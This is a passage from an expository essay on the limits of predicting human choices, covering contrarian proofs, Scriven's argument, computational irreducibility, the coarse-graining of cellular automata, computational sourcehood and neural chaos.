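The proof reaches its contradiction from a single wrong answer, so it applies only to predictors that must always be right. A fast predictor that is allowed mistakes could be wrong about the contrarian. Adding unused rules to the contrarian's program produces endless versions of it, and the predictor will be wrong about each of them. But these versions may be a tiny share of all deciders, and the proof doesn't establish how many other mistakes the predictor has to make. Lloyd mentions research on the halting problem with a similar finding, that every method must fail some of the time but better methods can have ever lower failure rates.

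Some theorems do cover methods that make mistakes. *Class Description*, part of an online catalogue of complexity classes, records that Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam proved a hierarchy theorem for heuristic methods that use random numbers. A heuristic method must work on most inputs but may fail on the rest. The theorem means that some problems need more time even when such failures are allowed. It would support Lloyd's informal claim if predicting people were one of those problems, but nobody has shown that it is.

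Lloyd also says that his conclusion holds whether or not the decider is deterministic. That is true if the predictor is deterministic, because it must still predict every deterministic decider, including the contrarian. A predictor that uses random numbers is harder to rule out. Suppose it only has to be right two times in three, and only for deciders that clearly lean one way. For the contrarian, it might answer yes half the time and no half the time. The contrarian does the opposite, so its answers are also evenly split. Since the contrarian no longer leans either way, the predictor doesn't have to be right about it, and there is no contradiction.

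The same difficulty has held up the general theory. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) explains that the usual way of proving a time hierarchy theorem for randomised methods requires researchers to ensure that the machine they construct always leans clearly towards one answer. They have proved only weaker versions, such as one in which the machine receives one extra bit of outside help. *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) likewise lists only results that add outside help, restrict the inputs or rely on an unproved assumption. The predictor that wavers over the contrarian has failed only as an exact predictor. If it had given a 50 per cent chance of a yes, its distributional prediction would have been correct.

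## Can a person defeat a prediction by reacting to it?

Nearly fifty years before Lloyd's proof about a contrarian program, the philosopher Scriven described a person who works out what forecasters will predict and then does the opposite (*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, 1965). He argued that even if physics were deterministic, nobody could rationally predict this person's choice, however much they knew.

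A contrarian can defeat a prediction by reacting to it only if they can find out what it is. Suppose John Smith can make either an omelette or pho, and forecasters conclude that he will make the omelette. If they keep this secret, he makes the omelette, even if he wants to prove them wrong. If they announce it before he cooks, he makes pho. He also makes pho if nobody tells him the prediction but he can work it out himself, because he knows what data the forecasters have and can repeat their calculation.

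Acting on a prediction can reveal it, even if the forecaster never announces it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver against collisions after seeing his record. The driver can tell from the refusal that she expects him to have another serious accident, and he may drive carefully enough to prove her wrong. For the same reason, Scriven advises anyone with secret data that predicts an opponent's behaviour not to use it until a great deal is at stake.

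### Scriven's proof

Scriven's proof assumes that the person can compute the prediction, chooses rationally, and cares more about surprising the forecasters than about the difference between the options. Suppose the omelette is worth 10 to John, the pho is worth 7, and surprising the forecasters is worth 4. If they predict the omelette, the pho gives him 7 + 4 = 11, so he makes the pho. If surprising them were worth only 2, the pho would give him 9, and he would make the omelette as predicted.

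Scriven also assumes that John knows all the information the forecasters are using and can work out what it implies before he has to choose. If this information implies that he will make the omelette, John works this out and makes pho, so the prediction is false. A prediction of pho fails in the same way. Scriven concludes that the information either contains a mistake or implies no prediction. He thought this more serious than the familiar problem of announced predictions, because forecasters can avoid that problem by keeping a prediction secret, but secrecy doesn't help if they can't make the prediction.

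Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that no one could defy a forecaster who knew everything about them. Someone with no special knowledge guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied all ten guesses, and the chance that none of them matched the psychologist's prediction is 1 in 1,024.

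This is convincing for announced predictions. But it doesn't show that Scriven could have worked out the psychologist's prediction for himself, which his proof requires.

### Who finishes first

Lewis and Richardson argue in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof assumes, without saying so, that both the forecasters and John can finish their calculations. The forecasters must be able to finish their prediction, since otherwise their failure would show only that they needed a better computer. John must also be able to finish repeating it. But the forecasters have to predict the result of John's calculation, and he has to repeat theirs, so any extra calculation by one side makes more work for the other.

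Suppose the forecasters and John each have to work through every step the other has time for, plus 100 steps of their own. If the forecasters have time for 1,000 steps and John has time for 500, the forecasters need 600 and finish. John needs 1,100, so he has to choose without knowing the prediction, and it comes true. If John has time for 2,000 steps instead, the forecasters need 2,100 and can only guess. They can't both finish, because each would need time for at least 100 more steps than the other.

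Lewis and Richardson don't prove that real predictions work like this, but they see no reason to believe that both sides could finish. Scriven wanted to show that a single contrarian could defeat every forecaster. Without the assumption that both sides could finish, his argument shows only that every forecaster could meet some contrarian they can't predict. Giving John unlimited computing time wouldn't help, because the forecasters could have unlimited time too, and neither side would ever stop unless both could finish.

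The statistician I. J. Good also connected the problem to computing speed in *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971). *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes the contest that Good, Lewis and Richardson seem to have had in mind. The forecasters secretly predict that John will cook the omelette. He finds out and switches to pho, so they secretly change their prediction to pho. He finds out again and switches back. Whoever calculates faster is ahead when John has to start cooking.

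A brain-scale simulation might help the forecasters in this contest even if it were no more accurate than a simpler method. John could reproduce in his head a forecast based on how many omelettes he made last year, but he would need his own supercomputer to reproduce one from a supercomputer simulating his brain. But the forecasters could also protect themselves with a small piece of private information, such as a shopping receipt that John doesn't know they have seen. Scriven himself says that a predictor with mysterious data or a mysterious skill can succeed for as long as the data or skill stays mysterious.

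John can also defend himself easily by choosing at random. If he picked fairly from ten dishes, the forecasters would be right only one time in ten, and he would not need to repeat any of their calculations. Lewis and Richardson treat this as a separate strategy because it makes John only as unpredictable as the device he uses to choose.

### Why more computing cannot save an announced prediction

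Faster computing doesn't help if the forecasters have to announce their prediction early enough for John to react. Following Rummens and Cuypers, let P be the announced prediction and A be what John does, with 0 for the omelette and 1 for the pho. The prediction is correct if P = A. But John always does the opposite of what is predicted, so A = 1 − P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

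The forecasters may still know what John will do. Suppose they have to announce something, and their rule is to say "omelette" whenever no announcement would come true. Then they know that John will make pho, but announcing that would change what he does. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the information does imply a correct prediction, contrary to what Scriven thought. An observer outside the universe, whose prediction John could never learn, could use the same information to work out both the announcement and John's response.

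The forecasters could avoid this problem by waiting until John has no time to change his mind. He probably couldn't defy a prediction announced a tenth of a second before he cracks the first egg. Experimenters have set up similar contests between people and machines that read their brain signals. Rummens and Cuypers think that waiting so long makes the idea of prediction rather meaningless, so they require the forecasters to announce the prediction at a fixed time before the act.

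P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans made a version of this argument in 1970, in terms of the predicted person's brain state. Rummens and Cuypers leave the brain out, because a simple machine can also do the opposite of what is predicted. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box that flashes green if someone feeds in the prediction "red", and red if they feed in "green". More information, time or computing power won't help a forecaster whose own prediction goes into the box. But a bystander who sees "red" go in can predict a green flash without simulating anything.

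Ismael uses the same point to criticise Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free. Even if John had a very fast way to predict his own decision, he could look at the result and decide otherwise. His ability to do so doesn't depend on how much computing the prediction takes.

Philosophers disagree about why even a perfect predictor can't give such a box a correct prediction. Ismael thinks nobody inside the universe can know its complete state at any past time, as Laplace's demon would have to. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, reports that Victor Gijsbers connects the problem to Turing's proof about the halting problem, while Garrett and Joaquin argue that the logical impossibility needs no further explanation. Explaining this box doesn't seem to require the halting problem, since anyone can list what the box does for each of its two inputs. Small measurement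 errors don't explain the failure either, since, as Dorst points out, someone could build the box so that such errors wouldn't change which light came on.

### Announced predictions that come true

Some predictions come true because people hear them. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money, they may cause it to fail. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

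Ismael thinks of a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction. When John decides to make the omelette, he can usually say what he will do, because his decision helps to make it happen. The forecasters have to work out what he will do from evidence.

Even when people react against a forecast, a forecaster can sometimes allow for their reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made this argument for market prices, and Herbert Simon made it for election polls in the same year. Suppose a candidate would win 62 per cent of the vote if the published forecast were 50 per cent. For every point the forecast rises above 50, half a per cent of voters switch to the other candidate, and for every point it falls below 50, half a per cent switch back. If P is the published forecast and V is the candidate's actual share, both in per cent, then:

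V = 62 − 0.5 × (P − 50)

A forecast of 62 percent would be wrong because it would reduce the candidate's share to 56 percent, but a forecast of 58 percent would be right because it would reduce the share to 58 percent.

A number like this is called a fixed point, because the forecast and the result are the same. There must be one if the vote changes with the forecast without jumping. In this example, a forecast of 0 would produce a vote of 87 per cent, which is above the forecast, and a forecast of 100 would produce 37 per cent, which is below it, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several quantities that affect one another.

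The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera explains that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. A pollster might estimate a good model of these reactions from earlier elections without simulating any voter's brain.

Scriven pointed out that the argument fails if the vote jumps at some forecast level. Suppose the candidate gets 53 per cent if the forecast is 50 or below, but only 47 per cent if it is higher, because some supporters desert a likely winner. A forecast of 53 then produces 47 and a forecast of 47 produces 53, so no published forecast can be right, even about who will win. If the candidate were more popular and the vote fell from 60 to 54 at the same forecast level, a forecast of 54 would be right.

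John's choice between two dishes has a jump too, because he must make one or the other. The forecasters might avoid the problem by announcing a 50 per cent chance of the omelette, if John responds by tossing a coin. But no probability they announce can be right if he makes pho whenever they give the omelette at least a 50 per cent chance, and the omelette whenever they give it less.

Distributional predictions can also fail for whole markets. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

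### Announcing the result of an emulation

Even with a perfect emulation of John, the forecasters couldn't truthfully tell him whether he will make the omelette or pho. They could test both announcements on the emulated John, but he would make whichever dish they didn't announce. The emulation would be correct each time, because the real John would react the same way.

Contrariness therefore limits which predictions forecasters can announce, whatever method they use, but it gives no reason to think that prediction requires a brain-scale simulation. A neighbour who has known John for years could predict his reaction just as well from his habit of proving people wrong. She would expect him to make pho if she told him he was about to make an omelette.

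## If no formula gives the answer, is step-by-step simulation the only way?

The neighbour who expects John Smith to defy her has no formula for his brain and doesn't simulate it. Premise 3 leaves out forecasts like hers, because it treats step-by-step simulation as the only option when there is no formula. Other options are easiest to see in systems much simpler than John.

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives an ideal pendulum as an example of a system with a closed-form solution. Its position at time t is:

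x(t) = A cos(ωt)

Here A is how far the pendulum swings to either side, and ω depends on how long each swing takes. As with the savings account, nobody has to work out the states in between.

Nobody has a formula like this for the ball in a pinball machine, let alone for a brain. Premise 2 is therefore true as far as anyone knows, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it.

### Three ways to count bacteria

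Suppose a bacterium splits in two, both halves split again, and so on, and none die. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares three ways of calculating how many there will be after n generations.

The first method adds one to the total for every bacterium that splits. That takes one addition in the first generation, two in the second and four in the third, or 2ⁿ − 1 altogether. The second method doubles the total once per generation, which takes n operations. The third uses the formula 2ⁿ and calculates it by repeated squaring, so the number of operations grows only with the logarithm of n. For 20 generations the three methods compare like this:

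| Method | Growth in the number of operations | Operations for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Add one for every bacterium that splits | 2ⁿ | 1,048,575 |
| Double the total in each generation | n | 20 |
| Calculate 2ⁿ by repeated squaring | log n | 5 |

The five operations in the last row are 2 × 2 = 4, 4 × 4 = 16, 16 × 2 = 32, 32 × 32 = 1,024 and 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576.

Even if nobody had discovered the formula, the second method would be much faster than the first, which takes about 52,000 times as many operations. So the lack of a formula doesn't rule out a faster method.

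The doubling method also goes step by step, working out the total for one generation at a time, but it tracks one number instead of a million bacteria. Similarly, a forecaster who had to go through every hour of John's night might need far fewer variables than John has neurons. Doubling works because all the bacteria behave alike. Since neurons don't all behave alike, someone would have to find out which summary variables predict John's behaviour, if any do.

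### Wolfram's suspicion about brains

Some systems may have no substantial shortcut of any kind. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system goes through.

Most of his examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

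Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step earlier. Patches of black therefore shrink from the edges and are easy to predict. Rule 30 is just as short, but when it starts from a single black cell, much of the resulting pattern looks random. Wolfram thinks the only way to find out what such a system will do is to run it.

According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a website about open mathematical problems, nobody has yet proved whether the column of cells below that first black cell ever starts to repeat. If it did, the column would have a shortcut, because anyone who knew the repeating part could work out the colour of its trillionth cell with a single division.

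Wolfram's general argument relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the conjecture that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system, including the forecaster's computer. He thinks that a forecaster could outrun such a system only with more sophisticated computations, and that none exist. But Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that researchers have shown only a few cellular automata to be universal, meaning that they can run any program, and that applying the principle to nature requires a further assumption.

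Wolfram has a better argument for systems that are known to be universal. No method can systematically predict such a system faster than it runs, because the system could emulate that method. Like Lloyd's theorem, this rules out only a method that is faster for everything the system might do, so even a proof that brains are universal would not show that predicting John's breakfast requires step-by-step simulation.

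Wolfram is more cautious about people. He strongly suspects that the brain's overall behaviour is an irreducible computation, and he believes that this is why the will seems free. He also suspects that the steps in a train of thought are often irreducible. He doesn't prove either claim. His example is a cellular automaton that follows a simple rule but whose behaviour seems in many ways to obey no definite laws. This shows that a system with simple rules can look unpredictable, but not that there is no shortcut to predicting what a brain will do.

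### Defining irreducibility exactly

Zwirn and Delahaye turned Wolfram's idea into a formal definition. They define a system as irreducible if every method of finding its nth state has to go through all the earlier states, or close copies of them.

*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that the definition has to include close copies, meaning methods whose steps differ only slightly from the system's own. Otherwise, a trivial change to the steps would be enough to make a system count as reducible. For example, a program could run a cellular automaton with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. This wouldn't be a shortcut, even though the program would never compute the actual rows in between.

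Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, says the copies must be close enough that a short calculation can turn each one into the real state, with no more work than roughly an average step of the whole computation. Zwirn also distinguishes a strong form of irreducibility, which applies to every n, from a weaker form that allows exceptions as long as there are infinitely many hard cases. If John always had toast on Sundays and there was no shortcut for the rest of the week, he could be irreducible only in the weaker sense.

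For strongly irreducible systems, Zwirn proves that no method can beat an efficient step-by-step computation by more than a constant factor. The result limits how the work grows as n increases, but still allows a method that is always a hundred times faster.

It is also hard to show that anything meets the definition. One of Zwirn's two candidates comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. The possible starting patterns are listed in some order, and the candidate is the number of the first n that are still alive after n steps. Finding this number seems to require running each pattern, but Zwirn adds that "a rigorous proof remains to be found".

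A process can seem irreducible even when a shortcut exists. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with rules that allowed a shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible. Likewise, someone who sees no shortcut when describing John by his neurons might be using the wrong description of him.

### What irreducibility would rule out

Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several definitions of irreducibility and finds that, even if somebody proved John's brain irreducible, none of them would make John unpredictable in the ordinary sense. Irreducibility rules out prediction only if the forecaster has to be right in every case, over unlimited time or with perfect precision.

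The restriction to unlimited time is there because definitions like Zwirn's compare how quickly the work grows, and a method whose work grows faster can still need fewer operations at first. Suppose a wasteful version of the doubling method needs 100 operations per generation. It will eventually be far faster than counting every bacterium, but for nine generations it takes 900 operations, while counting takes 511. A definition based on growth therefore doesn't determine which method is faster over a fixed period, such as one night.

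How precise the answer must be matters more for predicting people. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that even an amoeba has found good approximate answers to problems that are very hard to solve exactly, and that the time it took grew only in proportion to the size of the problem.

He argues that predictions generally are better or worse, and seldom simply right or wrong. One way to grade them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a choice between two dishes, the score for one morning is:

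(p₁ − E₁)² + (p₂ − E₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the forecaster gave to the two dishes. E is 1 for the dish John makes and 0 for the other. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all mornings, and lower is better.

A forecaster who gives the right dish a probability of 100 per cent every morning scores 0, and one who always gives the wrong dish 100 per cent scores 2. Suppose two other forecasters each favour the right dish on six mornings out of ten. The first always gives the dish she favours 60 per cent and scores 0.48. The second always gives his 90 per cent and scores 0.66, because he is overconfident. He would have scored better, at 0.5, by always giving each dish 50 per cent.

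Irreducibility could stop a fast forecaster from reliably scoring 0, but that wouldn't rule out a score of 0.05, which would be good enough for almost any purpose.

Tabatabaei Ghomi disagrees with philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who use irreducibility to explain why some phenomena can be predicted only by simulation. He argues that if predictions must be perfect, everything in nature is unpredictable, because no real prediction is perfectly accurate. If good predictions are enough, irreducibility doesn't guarantee that simulation is the only way to get them.

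This objection also counts against premise 3, but it doesn't give the forecaster a method. Some irreducible systems might have no fast, good approximation either. An approximate prediction of John's breakfast has to assign probabilities to the possible dishes, because there is nothing halfway between an omelette and pho. Whether a fast method can give good probabilities depends on the system, and we can only find out by looking for one.

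### Simplifying cellular automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain each of the 256 simplest cellular automata.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single larger cell, whose colour depended on the pattern inside the block. Then they checked whether these larger cells followed a rule of their own. To pass, the new rule had to meet one condition for every possible starting row: running the original automaton for N steps and then simplifying had to give the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule for one step.

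Rule 146 shows how this can work. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if one neighbour was the only black cell of the three. The pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The blocks follow rule 128, under which patches of black simply shrink.

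Under rule 146, a run of three or more black cells can come only from a run two cells longer, so long runs lose a cell at each end at every step. A run of 21 black cells shrinks to 21 − 2 × 9 = 3 after nine steps, whatever the cells around it do. A simple formula therefore gives the run's length, even though the pattern as a whole looks random and has no known shortcut.

The simplification loses all detail smaller than a block. A block with one black cell and a block with none both count as white, although the difference can greatly affect how the original automaton develops. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld changed such a detail in the starting row of rule 146. The effects spread without limit in the original automaton, but the coarse version stayed exactly the same. Other simplifications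 lose only details that stop mattering after a few steps, but they save much less work.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. They didn't know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether their search was too small, though in the longer paper they suspected the latter.

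The figure of 240 overstates the result, because some of the simplifications are slight or trivial. The most important case is rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could call irreducible on the basis of a proof. With blocks of six cells, they reduced the 64 possible blocks to 63, which hardly helps. They also found a coarse version in which everything turns white after one step, but they call it trivial. It works because the pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row of rule 110 but never afterwards. A forecaster can use this version only to predict that the pattern won't come back.

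They found a more useful example outside the 256 rules, in a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Albert and Culik. If the unspecified parts of its rule are filled in suitably, the automaton has a coarse version with only four colours, which never change. This version preserves three kinds of lasting structure and loses the more complicated details.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a single lane. Each black cell is a car, which moves forward one cell if the next cell is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-colour automaton shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where there are jams. It loses a car's exact position within its pair, but that isn't needed to predict whether there will be a jam.

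*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from cases like these that irreducibility in general reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple law pV = nRT. That conclusion is too strong, because the relevant variables depend on the question. The gas law doesn't predict where one molecule will be, for example. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) makes the more careful claim that an irreducible process may still have some predictable aggregate quantities.

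How many eggs John eats in a year may be an aggregate of this kind, since it depends little on what he remembers on any one morning, but his choice next Tuesday may depend on the details that a summary leaves out. Brains also differ from these automata, in which every cell follows the same short rule. The experiments show that some questions about a system can have simple answers even when its detailed behaviour is irreducible, but they don't show which questions about John are like that.

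### Does an exact predictor have to contain a copy of the person?

The forecasters might insist on predicting the exact dish and not mind how long the computer takes. Krumm and Müller conjecture that its computation would still typically contain a copy of John's thoughts. They base this on a property they call "computational sourcehood". A process has this property if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation of everything relevant in it.

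Irreducibility mainly concerns how fast a prediction can be made, while sourcehood concerns what happens inside the predictor, even if the prediction takes a thousand years. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) draws the same distinction. Krumm and Müller care about sourcehood because it bears on free will. If every successful prediction has to include John's thoughts, he can reasonably regard them as the source of his choice. The conjecture would also matter to writers who worry about harm to simulated people, since even a slow prediction might contain one of them.

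Krumm and Müller make the idea precise by treating the person as a Turing machine, as Lloyd did. The machine's work tape represents John's brain, and its output tape represents his visible actions. The computer in the safe is a universal Turing machine.

The universal machines in textbooks do this by simulation. Krumm and Müller describe one designed by the computer scientist Fred Hennie. Its tape holds the rules of the machine it is simulating, a copy of that machine's tape and that machine's current state. In each cycle, Hennie's machine finds the rule that fits the current state and symbol, changes the copied tape accordingly and updates the state. After each cycle, anyone who knows the layout can read off exactly what the simulated machine would have on its tape at that point. If the simulated machine were John, these readings would show his whole night in order.

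Krumm and Müller wanted to know whether every universal machine has to work like this, and they tried four ways of stating the conjecture.

Their first version of the claim, that every universal machine simulates every other machine step by step, is false. A wasteful machine might respond to any input by calculating an enormous prime number, then halt without writing anything. Someone could build a universal machine that checks for this machine and, when it finds it, skips the calculation and halts. Adding unused states to the wasteful machine creates infinitely many versions of it, and the universal machine could skip the work for all of them.

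The second version required step-by-step simulation only for infinitely many machines. But those machines might all be trivial variations on a single one, so this would establish very little. The third version therefore required a "sufficiently diverse" set of machines. The first three versions also required a simple way to read the simulated machine's state off the universal machine's tape, but "simple" was difficult to define.

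If the reading method could do any calculation, a machine that only counts seconds, like a clock, would qualify as a simulation of John. If the clock's tape had a million marks, the reading method could run John's program for a million steps itself and report the result. Requiring the reading method to be fast doesn't prevent this. The clock adds a mark to its tape at every step, so even a method limited to a fixed time per mark has enough time for the whole simulation.

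A strict definition of "simple" has the opposite problem, because it can exclude real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates other machines but encrypts every cell of their working tape except the one in use. Finding the key for the nth cell can take about 2²ⁿ steps, or roughly 10³⁰ for the 50th cell, so no simple method could read the simulated machine's state. They give this argument informally and list the three assumptions it needs, but they think it is strong enough to show that the third version can't work as it stands.

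Their final version drops simplicity and instead requires a reading method that preserves structure, so similar states of the universal machine should represent similar states of John. An ordinary simulation meets this requirement, because changing one symbol on John's tape changes only a few symbols in the copy. The clock fails, because two of John's states that differ in a single symbol may correspond to clock readings extremely far apart. But Krumm and Müller couldn't define "similar" rigorously, and they left the conjecture unsettled. They published the paper in 2023 as *Free Agency and Determinism: Is There a Sensible Definition of Computational Sourcehood?*

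Even if Krumm and Müller proved it, premise 4 would need more support. They identify John with the relevant abstract elements of what goes on in his brain, such as his thoughts and emotions. A predictor might have to represent those elements but not every neuron and synapse.

### A lookup table and a predictor that is right nine times in ten

An exact predictor could use a lookup table instead of a copy of John. Suppose his choice of dish depends on only three yes-or-no facts: whether it is his late wife's birthday, whether he watched a film about Vietnam the night before, and whether there are eggs in the house. A table with 2³ = 8 rows covers every case. The forecaster finds the right row and reads off the dish, without any step that resembles John's grief.

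Someone has to fill in the table first. If the forecasters do it by running an emulation of John in all eight situations, they have still copied him, only earlier. But they could also watch him for a few years and write down what he makes, without reproducing his thoughts about his wife.

Tables become impractical when many facts matter. With 100 yes-or-no facts, a table would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, too many to fill in or store. A table is therefore a realistic alternative to simulation only if a few facts determine what John does, or if many situations can share a row.

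A table for John would not refute the sourcehood conjecture. No finite table can replace a universal machine, which has to reproduce infinitely many other machines. But someone could add John's table to a universal machine that simulates everybody else step by step. The machine would still be universal, and the conjecture could still be true of it, because Krumm and Müller's later versions allow exceptions. Krumm and Müller accept that a particular machine, such as John, might need step-by-step simulation on many universal machines but not on all. So a proof of the conjecture would not show that every exact predictor of John contains a copy of him.

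The conjecture concerns machines that reproduce every output exactly, so it doesn't apply to a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose John makes the omelette on most mornings when he has eggs and pho on most mornings when he doesn't. A forecaster who checks only whether he has eggs can be right on 90 mornings out of 100 without knowing anything about his thoughts. If she assigns a 90 per cent probability to the dish she predicts each morning, her Brier score is 0.18.

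Whether that is good enough depends on what she wants to do. If her mistakes are independent of one another, she has a 48 per cent chance of getting a whole week right, but only about a 4 per cent chance of getting 30 days right. Someone who needed a perfect month would have to do much better, and at some point that might take a working copy of John. But the first improvements could take little extra computation. If she also checked whether it was his late wife's birthday, her table would grow from two rows to four.

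## What does chaos in the brain do to the claim?

An exact simulation of John Smith's brain has to start from the voltage of every neuron. If his brain is chaotic, tiny errors in those voltages grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess, which could happen long before breakfast. A forecaster who only checks whether John has eggs doesn't need to know any of the voltages.

A system can be chaotic without any randomness. Suppose we start with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step multiply it by 10 and drop the whole-number part. Then 0.31416 becomes 0.1416, then 0.416, then 0.16. An error in the fifth decimal place moves to the first after four steps. The system has a closed-form solution, since the state after n steps is the fractional part of 10ⁿ times the starting number. But we can't use it to predict the tenth step if we know only five digits of the starting number.

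Chaos is therefore a different problem from the lack of a formula, because a better method of calculation may make a formula unnecessary but can't supply digits that nobody measured.

### How the horizon depends on the first error

The Lyapunov time of a chaotic system is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Its inverse is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate. A positive exponent means the system is chaotic, and a negative one means small errors die out. When the exponent is near zero, at the "edge of chaos", small errors neither grow nor shrink quickly.

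If the initial error is δ and the Lyapunov time is τ, the error after time t is δ × e^(t/τ). The forecast becomes useless when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the horizon:

horizon = τ × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose the voltages in John's brain have a Lyapunov time of 20 milliseconds. The forecasters measure them to within 0.001 millivolts and can tolerate an error of 1 millivolt. They can then predict the voltages for 20 × ln(1,000), or about 138 milliseconds. A scanner a thousand times as precise would extend this to 276 milliseconds. Every thousandfold improvement adds another 138 milliseconds, or 6.9 Lyapunov times, which is why Heninger and Johnson say that better measurement brings only logarithmic returns.

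The eight hours between the scan of John's flat and his breakfast contain 1.44 million Lyapunov times, so the initial error would have to be about 10⁶²⁵⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than the final error they can tolerate, which is far beyond any scanner. The computer's rounding would also be a problem. Scientific software usually stores numbers to about 16 digits, and an error in the last digit would grow as large as the number itself in 37 Lyapunov times, or 0.74 seconds.

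More digits would reduce the rounding errors, but Heninger and Johnson list other sources of error that no computer can remove, including heat, quantum effects and outside forces that the model omits. However, the formula applies only to quantities that the chaos affects, so a neighbour can still predict that John will have eaten by nine.

### Restarting a piece of rat cortex

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, measured how quickly errors grow in a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex that processes touch. The model had 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, and it included the noise found in real neurons. For example, a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, and the model used random numbers to determine when this happened.

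Nolte and colleagues ran the model, saved its complete state and restarted it twice from that state with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. Over the first 40 milliseconds, the similarity between the runs fell with a time constant of 22.7 milliseconds when they measured it by the difference in voltage, and 11.5 milliseconds when they measured it by correlation. A time constant is the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. The decline didn't follow a simple exponential curve throughout, and a slight similarity due to the shared start lasted for about 400 milliseconds on the first measure and 200 on the second.

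These time constants aren't Lyapunov times, because new noise kept pushing the runs apart. To test for chaos itself, Nolte and colleagues used the same random numbers in both runs and added a single spike to one neuron in one of them. The runs diverged more slowly, but the voltages eventually differed about as much as they had when the noise differed. Even a tiny pulse of current, which shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually had the same effect.

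The growth came from the connections between neurons. When Nolte and colleagues fed each neuron a fixed recording of its incoming spikes, so that the neurons could no longer affect one another, an extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance. Some features of the activity were fairly steady even in the noisy runs. Most neurons' spike counts per second varied much less than they would have if the neurons had fired completely at random.

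Nolte and colleagues then gave the model input like the signals from a rat's whiskers, using spikes recorded in a living animal. When they repeated the same input, a small group of neurons fired at the same times in every run, to within milliseconds. Their timing was this reliable only during parts of the input. The reliability also depended on connections within the cortex, which spread and strengthened the reliable signals. So the network that amplified errors without this input could also help to overcome them.

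The input didn't eliminate the chaos. Two runs restarted from the same state still drifted apart about as quickly as before, but they remained somewhat similar because they received the same signals. Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown (2014), in *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks*, found a similar effect in a simpler chaotic network. They gave it the same input from many different starting states, and a typical neuron's firing pattern had less than a third as many bits of unpredictability as random firing at the same rate.

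An emulation of John might therefore stay closer to him if it received everything he saw and heard. But a forecaster working at dawn would also have to predict what John will see and hear at breakfast.

### An extra spike in a living brain

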